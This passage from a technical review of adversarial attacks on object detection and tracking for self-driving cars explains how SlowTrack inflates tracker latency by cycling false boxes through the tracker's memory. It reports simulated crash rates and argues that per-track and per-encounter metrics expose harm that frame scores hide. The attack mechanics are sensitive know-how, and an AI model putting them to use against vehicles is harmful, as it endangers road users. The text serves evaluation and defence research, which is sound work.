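An attack can also leave every real object detected and delay the answer. If perception takes τ seconds longer, the car needs

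d = v × τ + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 30 mph, one extra second adds 13.4 meters, which almost doubles the 15-meter braking distance.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the main example of a delay attack on tracking. Earlier delay attacks flooded the detector with false boxes, but detectors usually cap the number of boxes they pass on. SlowTrack gets around the cap by exploiting the tracker's memory. It makes false boxes appear in one region of the image for H frames, so that the tracker confirms them, and then moves to another region. The tracker keeps each abandoned group for up to R frames, and the attack shows each group again just before it would expire. With a cap of 100 boxes and R = 30, the tracker could hold as many as 3,000 false tracks. It must compare each new box with all of them, so matching time grows with R. A longer R therefore makes this attack stronger, even though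 it protects tracks against hiding attacks.

On the SORT tracker with a YOLOv5 detector, SlowTrack raised processing time per frame from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082. The two older attacks raised it to 199 and 411 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues then added these delays to Baidu Apollo in a simulator, with ten runs in each of two scenarios, a lane change by another car and a stop-sign intersection. The Apollo car never crashed without an attack.

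| Attack on SORT | Processing time | Extra distance at 30 mph | Crashes, lane change | Crashes, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges (PS) | 199 ms | 2.4 m | 10% | 20% |
| Overload | 411 ms | 5.2 m | 30% | 40% |
| SlowTrack | 1,082 ms | 14.2 m | 100% | 90% |

Across four trackers, SlowTrack caused crashes in 95% of runs and the older attacks in about 30%. The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, probably from an earlier version. Crash rates follow the delays for SORT but not for the other trackers. ByteTrack crashed in 80% to 90% of runs with a delay of about 0.6 seconds, while BoT-SORT crashed in only 40% to 50% under an older attack with a delay of almost 2.5 seconds a frame. Delay alone cannot explain that difference, so the SORT results deserve the most weight.

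SlowTrack's main version changes the video's pixels and requires the attacker to know the detector. A preliminary patch version slowed SORT even more, but only on recorded images. No physical test on a moving car supports the crash rates.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a slowdown measured on a model doesn't by itself predict that the surrounding system will fail. The outcome also depends on how much time the system has to spare, whether a timeout cuts the computation short, whether delays accumulate from frame to frame, and what the system does when a result is late. A car may lose only time if it slows down when perception falls behind, but it may crash if it keeps driving on its last result.

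Limiting the results that leave an expensive step is different from limiting the work that enters it. The detector's cap on boxes limits what each frame adds, but the tracker's workload adds up over as many as R frames. A cap on the number of live tracks would bound that workload directly, but the tracker would then have to choose which tracks to drop, and a flood of false tracks could push out a real one.

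## Measuring attacks by track instead of by frame

Two encounters with the same per-frame success rate can produce very different tracking results. Suppose a camera observes an object for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second, and a hiding attack makes the detector miss it in 48 of them (80%). In encounter A, the detector misses the object in four frames, finds it in the fifth, and repeats this pattern 12 times. In encounter B, it misses the object in frames 1 to 48 and finds it in frames 49 to 60. The tracker uses H = 3 and R = 30 and keeps reporting tracks while they coast.

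If the tracker starts with a confirmed track, A does no harm because the count of misses only reaches four before each reset to zero, far short of the 30 that delete a track. In B, the 30th miss deletes the track in frame 30. The detection in frame 49 starts a new track, and the third detection in a row confirms it in frame 51. The object therefore has no confirmed track in frames 30 to 50, or 21 of the 60 frames (35%).

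If the tracker has no track at the start, A is the worse encounter. In A, each detection starts a tentative track and the miss in the next frame deletes it, so the object lacks a confirmed track in every frame (100%). In B, the tracker confirms the object in frame 51, as before, so the object lacks a track in frames 1 to 50 (83%).

### Scores for one encounter

Researchers can find the longest miss run without a tracker, and comparing it with R is enough to tell whether an existing track survives.

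Time to track loss is the number of frames from the start of the attack to the deletion of the track. When the track outlasts the encounter, as in A, we know only that the time exceeds 60 frames, and an average has to account for that. Suppose an attack deletes the track in one encounter out of 20, after 30 frames. Averaging only the encounters with a deletion gives 30 frames, which makes a weak attack look fast. Plotting the share of tracks that remain after each number of frames avoids this problem.

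The share of the encounter without a confirmed track covers both deletion and delayed confirmation, and is the closest measure of what a planner receives. The last two rows of the table show the identity switches and fragmentation described earlier.

| Score | A, track exists | B, track exists | A, no track yet | B, no track yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
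| Longest miss run | 4 | 48 | 4 | 48 |
| Time to track loss | over 60 frames | 30 frames | no track to lose | no track to lose |
| Frame in which a new track is confirmed | none needed | 51 | never | 51 |
| Share without a confirmed track | 0% | 35% | 100% | 83% |
| Identity switches | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fragmentation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the tracker never reports A, then A's identity switches and fragmentation are both zero because it has no track. Both scores should therefore be reported with the share of cases in which A has no track, because otherwise an attack that hides A completely would look harmless.

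Fragmentation also depends on whether the tracker outputs coasting tracks. If it omits them, as ByteTrack does, the existing track in A disappears and resumes 12 times, and the object is absent from the output in 80% of frames, the same as the per-frame success rate. In B the object is absent in 83% of frames. Some tools count its return under a new identity as a fragmentation, while others count it only as an identity switch, so a paper has to state which rule it uses.

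### Scores in recent attack papers

Huang and colleagues report a tracking success rate for their adversarial clothing and a maximum frame loss, which is the longest continuous failure. They use "maximum frame loss" for both the detector's misses and the tracker's losses, which can differ a lot. In B, when a track already exists, the detector's longest failure is 48 frames and the tracker's is 21.

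The tracking success rate is probably the share of a 130-frame sequence in which the tracker has lost the person. Eight of the twelve published rates equal a whole number of frames out of 130, to the last decimal place. For the tracker SiamRPN++, the three rates correspond to 6, 8 and 6 frames, and the three longest losses are also 6, 8 and 6 frames. If that is how the rate was calculated, it is still a share of frames, but measured on the tracker's output, like the share without a confirmed track in the table above.

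Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose three scores for whole videos in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. SeqASR is the share of frames in each video in which the attack succeeds, averaged over videos. CVaR is the detector's mean confidence over the frames in which it was most confident, so it describes the attack when it is weakest. NDR is the share of videos in which the detector never finds the person.

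None of the three scores distinguishes A from B. Both have a SeqASR of 80% and 12 detected frames, and neither counts toward NDR. Shuffling a video's frames changes none of these scores, but a tracker depends on frame order. NDR is still useful, because a tracker that relies on detections can't create a track for someone the detector never finds, whatever H is. But it is stricter than necessary, since A also keeps a new object from getting a track. SysHA, the score for cars that remember signs, estimates something similar from frame scores.

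Long and colleagues define three measures for attacks on trackers in their paper on printed patches:

- TASR = (drop in MOTA + drop in IDF1) / (2 × share of boxes under attack)
- IOR = identity switches / (frames in the video / frames in one continuous attack)
- STASR = (added false boxes + added identity switches) / (attacked boxes + largest possible number of switches)

MOTA and IDF1 are standard tracking scores, explained below. TASR divides the damage to the whole scene by the share of it that the attacker touched. In the tests, the attacks covered half of all boxes, so the TASR of 94.6 against ByteTrack on MOT17 means that MOTA and IDF1 fell by 47.3 points on average, not that 94.6% of attacks succeeded.

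IOR assumes at most one switch per attack. If a 600-frame video consists of 20-frame attacks, the maximum is 30 switches, and 15 switches give an IOR of 50%. IOR and STASR both leave out missed objects, so an attack that hides a person completely and adds no false boxes scores zero on both.

IOR and TASR respond to different kinds of damage. When Long and colleagues removed the part of training that shapes the competing false box, IOR against ByteTrack fell from 79.5 to 7.2, while TASR fell only to 61.3. When they removed the part that lowers the detector's confidence in the real person, TASR fell to 21.9 and IOR only to 52.6.

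### What MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA reward

Benchmarks usually score trackers with three numbers. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, used all three to measure attacks on four trackers in simulated traffic. The first is multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / real objects

MOTA sums its counts over every frame. It mostly measures detection, because a missed object counts as an error in every frame where it is missed, while an identity switch counts only once. MOTA has no lower limit, since a detector can report any number of false objects. In the worst case that Wu and colleagues measured, their attack made the detector YOLOv3 report so many small false boxes that MOTA fell to −772.60%, or almost nine errors for every real box. When the attack used one fixed pattern for all frames, YOLOv3 labeled most of the false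 boxes "bird" and YOLOv4 labeled most of them "chair". Wu and colleagues note that driving systems often filter out such boxes, so a very low MOTA can overstate the harm to a car.

IDF1 rewards keeping one identity for a long time. It pairs each real object with the one track that fits it best over the whole video and counts every frame outside that pairing as an error:

IDF1 = 2 × correct frames / (2 × correct frames + extra track frames + uncovered object frames)

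HOTA is the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy. Benchmarks calculate it at several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one, then average the results. Detection accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct, false and missed boxes. Association accuracy measures, for each correct box, how much the object's true track overlaps with the predicted track.

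If B starts with an existing track, MOTA is 63%, IDF1 is 59% and HOTA is 51%, assuming accurate boxes. MOTA is higher than IDF1 because it counts the new identity in frame 51 as one error, while IDF1 also counts the last ten frames as errors, since they belong to the second track.

Similar HOTA values can come from different failures. Bouzidi and colleagues tested the tracker MOTR on the crowded videos of MOT20, where its HOTA was 55.06 without an attack. Two older attacks, Daedalus and F&F, reduced this to 42.07 and 41.36. Daedalus slightly raised detection accuracy, from 40.57 to 41.54, but cut association accuracy from 75.89 to 43.63. F&F cut detection accuracy to 31.84 and association accuracy to 55.04. For a car, F&F would probably be more serious, because it also reduces detection accuracy.

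### How an average hides one object

All three scores give every object the same weight. Suppose a 60-frame clip shows 20 objects in every frame and the tracker is perfect except for one error.

| Error | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian in the car's path never has a track | 95.0% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| A billboard beside the road produces one false object in every frame | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
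| A distant pedestrian gets a new identity halfway through | 99.9% | 97.5% | 98.7% |

The car could kill someone in the first case and would probably drive normally in the others, yet IDF1 differs by at most 0.2 points. Losing one person affects the score even less in a crowd. MOT20 averages about 150 people per frame, so losing one of them for a whole video lowers MOTA by 0.7 points.

Long and colleagues object to measures that follow only the attacked person, because these ignore harm to bystanders, whose identities may switch or whose boxes may vanish. Surveillance operators therefore have good reason to look at the whole scene. Dividing by the share of attacked boxes, as TASR does, also restores some sensitivity to a single victim. If the pedestrian in the first row is the only target, 5% of the boxes are under attack and TASR is about 76%. A driving test still needs a separate result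 for the object the car has to avoid.

nuScenes, a public driving dataset with a tracking benchmark, adds two measures in seconds. Track initialization time runs from an object's first appearance until the tracker first reports it. Longest gap is the longest continuous stretch in which the tracker fails to report the object. If the tracker never reports it, the benchmark assigns the object's whole duration to both measures.

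With no track at the start, initialization takes 50 frames (1.7 seconds) in B and the full two seconds in A. With an existing track, the longest gap is 0.7 seconds in B and zero in A. These measures describe an attack better than MOTA does, because a planner can compare seconds with braking time. But the nuScenes benchmark averages them over many objects and labels objects only twice a second. At 30 frames a second, a gap of up to 14 frames can fall between two labeled frames and be missed.

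### A stricter test that still counts images

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* proposes the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), which uses a stricter definition of a hidden person. The usual rule counts an attack as successful if no predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. If the detector reports only a pedestrian's upper body, in a box covering 40% of the person, the IoU is 0.4 and the attack counts as a success. A car would still brake for that box, and a tracker that accepts an IoU of 0.2 would still match it to the existing track.

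PASR is the share of images in which the attack hides at least one person, among those in which the detector finds someone without the patch. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box.

The test is strict for each person, but the rule for whole images partly offsets this because hiding any one person counts as a success. If a patch hides each person independently with a 5% probability, it succeeds on 5% of images with one person and 40% of images with ten. In dense crowds the test can also become too strict, because a box around a neighbor may touch the hidden person. The paper justifies counting images on the grounds that physical tests usually report the number of video frames in which an attack succeeds. But counting frames doesn't distinguish A from B, which would both have a PASR of 80% if the detector's misses left no box near the object.

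### A reporting protocol

A useful test counts encounters instead of frames. *UAV-Track VLA* (2026) does this for drones that follow a target, though its tests include no attacker. An episode fails if the target stays out of range or out of view for longer than a set tolerance, so brief losses don't count. With a tolerance of 30 frames, B would fail and A would pass.

An encounter can begin when the detector would first find the unaltered object and end when the object leaves the view. For a car, it should end at the last point at which the car can brake in time. Each encounter then gives one outcome, such as whether the tracker had a confirmed track when the encounter ended. Researchers should run the analysis both with and without an existing track, because the ranking of A and B depends on which is used.

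Every result should be reported with H, R and the frame rate. Suppose the detector processes only every third frame of B, which is 10 frames a second, and R is 10 frames so that a track still lasts one second without a detection. The detector then misses the object in 16 frames and finds it in 4. The tracker deletes the track in frame 10 and confirms a new one in frame 19, so the object lacks a track in 9 of 20 frames. That is 45% instead of 35%, because the three detections needed to confirm a new track now take three times as long.

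R varies too much between real trackers for one value to be enough. The table gives the share of each encounter that an object spends without a confirmed track, when H = 3 and the object has a confirmed track at the start.

| R | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83% |
| 4 | 95% | 78% |
| 5 | 0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0% | 68% |
| 30 | 0% | 35% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% |

A drops from 95% to zero between R = 4 and R = 5, while B declines steadily. A paper that tests only R = 4 would rank A as more harmful than B, and one that tests only R = 5 would rank A as harmless. The order of hits and misses is easy to publish, since "48 misses, 12 hits" describes B completely. If papers also published box positions and confidence scores, other researchers could run their own trackers on the same footage.

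Researchers should also report results by distance, along with the vehicle's speed, so that readers can work out how many frames the camera captures over each stretch of road. Where they can run the whole vehicle, they should report violation or collision rates alongside the track scores.

A clean baseline is the same test without the attack. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) reports each real-world success rate alongside the rate at which the tracker assigns wrong identities without an attack. It also calculates the rates on unedited footage, so the performers' failed attempts are included. The baseline can be substantial. If the tracking success rate that Huang and colleagues report is a share of 130 frames, ByteTrack lost the person in 11 of them without any adversarial clothing.

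Finally, the uncertainty has to reflect the number of encounters, because 60 similar frames provide much less information than 60 separate tests. A standard approximation for the effective number of frames is

effective frames = frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames in the same encounter. Take 20 encounters of 60 frames with an 80% success rate. Treating all 1,200 frames as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2 points. With ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 39 and the interval is about ±12 points. If every encounter succeeds or fails as a whole, the interval is about ±17 points.

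In their tests of driving models that reason in language, Fernandez and colleagues compared attacked and clean frames using generalized estimating equations, a regression method that accounts for correlation within a trial. A simpler method is to resample whole encounters at random many times and see how much the score varies. For rare failures, confidence depends on the number of encounters, not the number of frames. To rule out a 5% chance of track loss with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 independent encounters without a loss.

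### The case for keeping frame scores

Computing a frame score requires only separate images, a detector and a rule for what counts as a miss. Attack designers can do this thousands of times while training a patch, and a newcomer can reproduce the score without a vehicle or a tracker. Track scores require continuous video, and each encounter contributes only one outcome, so comparing two similar attacks takes many more recordings.

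The frame score also doesn't depend on the tracker. A paper that reports only track loss at R = 30 is of little use to someone whose system uses R = 6. Trackers with learned memory have no R, but their input still comes from images in which an attack succeeds or fails. A low frame score can rule out one kind of harm even if we don't know which frames the attack succeeded in. In a 60-frame encounter with R = 30, an attack that hides the object in fewer than half the frames can't cause 30 misses in a row.

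In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) likewise call per-frame success a useful baseline that is no longer enough to describe operational risk. Their survey arranges evaluation in five stages, from per-frame scores on a single model to tests that combine visible and thermal cameras, with tracking and identity scores in the fourth. They write that far fewer papers cover all five stages than cover the early ones, though they give no count. Placing tracking so late makes it seem like more work than it is. If researchers film a printed patch continuously in the second stage, they can run a tracker on the same footage.

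Frame scores are less comparable across papers than they look. Huang and colleagues also scored plain white clothing, which isn't designed to fool detectors. Against YOLOv2, its "attack success rate" was 14.29% when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.1 to count as correct, 42.29% at 0.7 and 98.86% at 0.9. Two frame scores are comparable only if they use the same IoU and confidence thresholds, cover the same distances and exclude the same frames.
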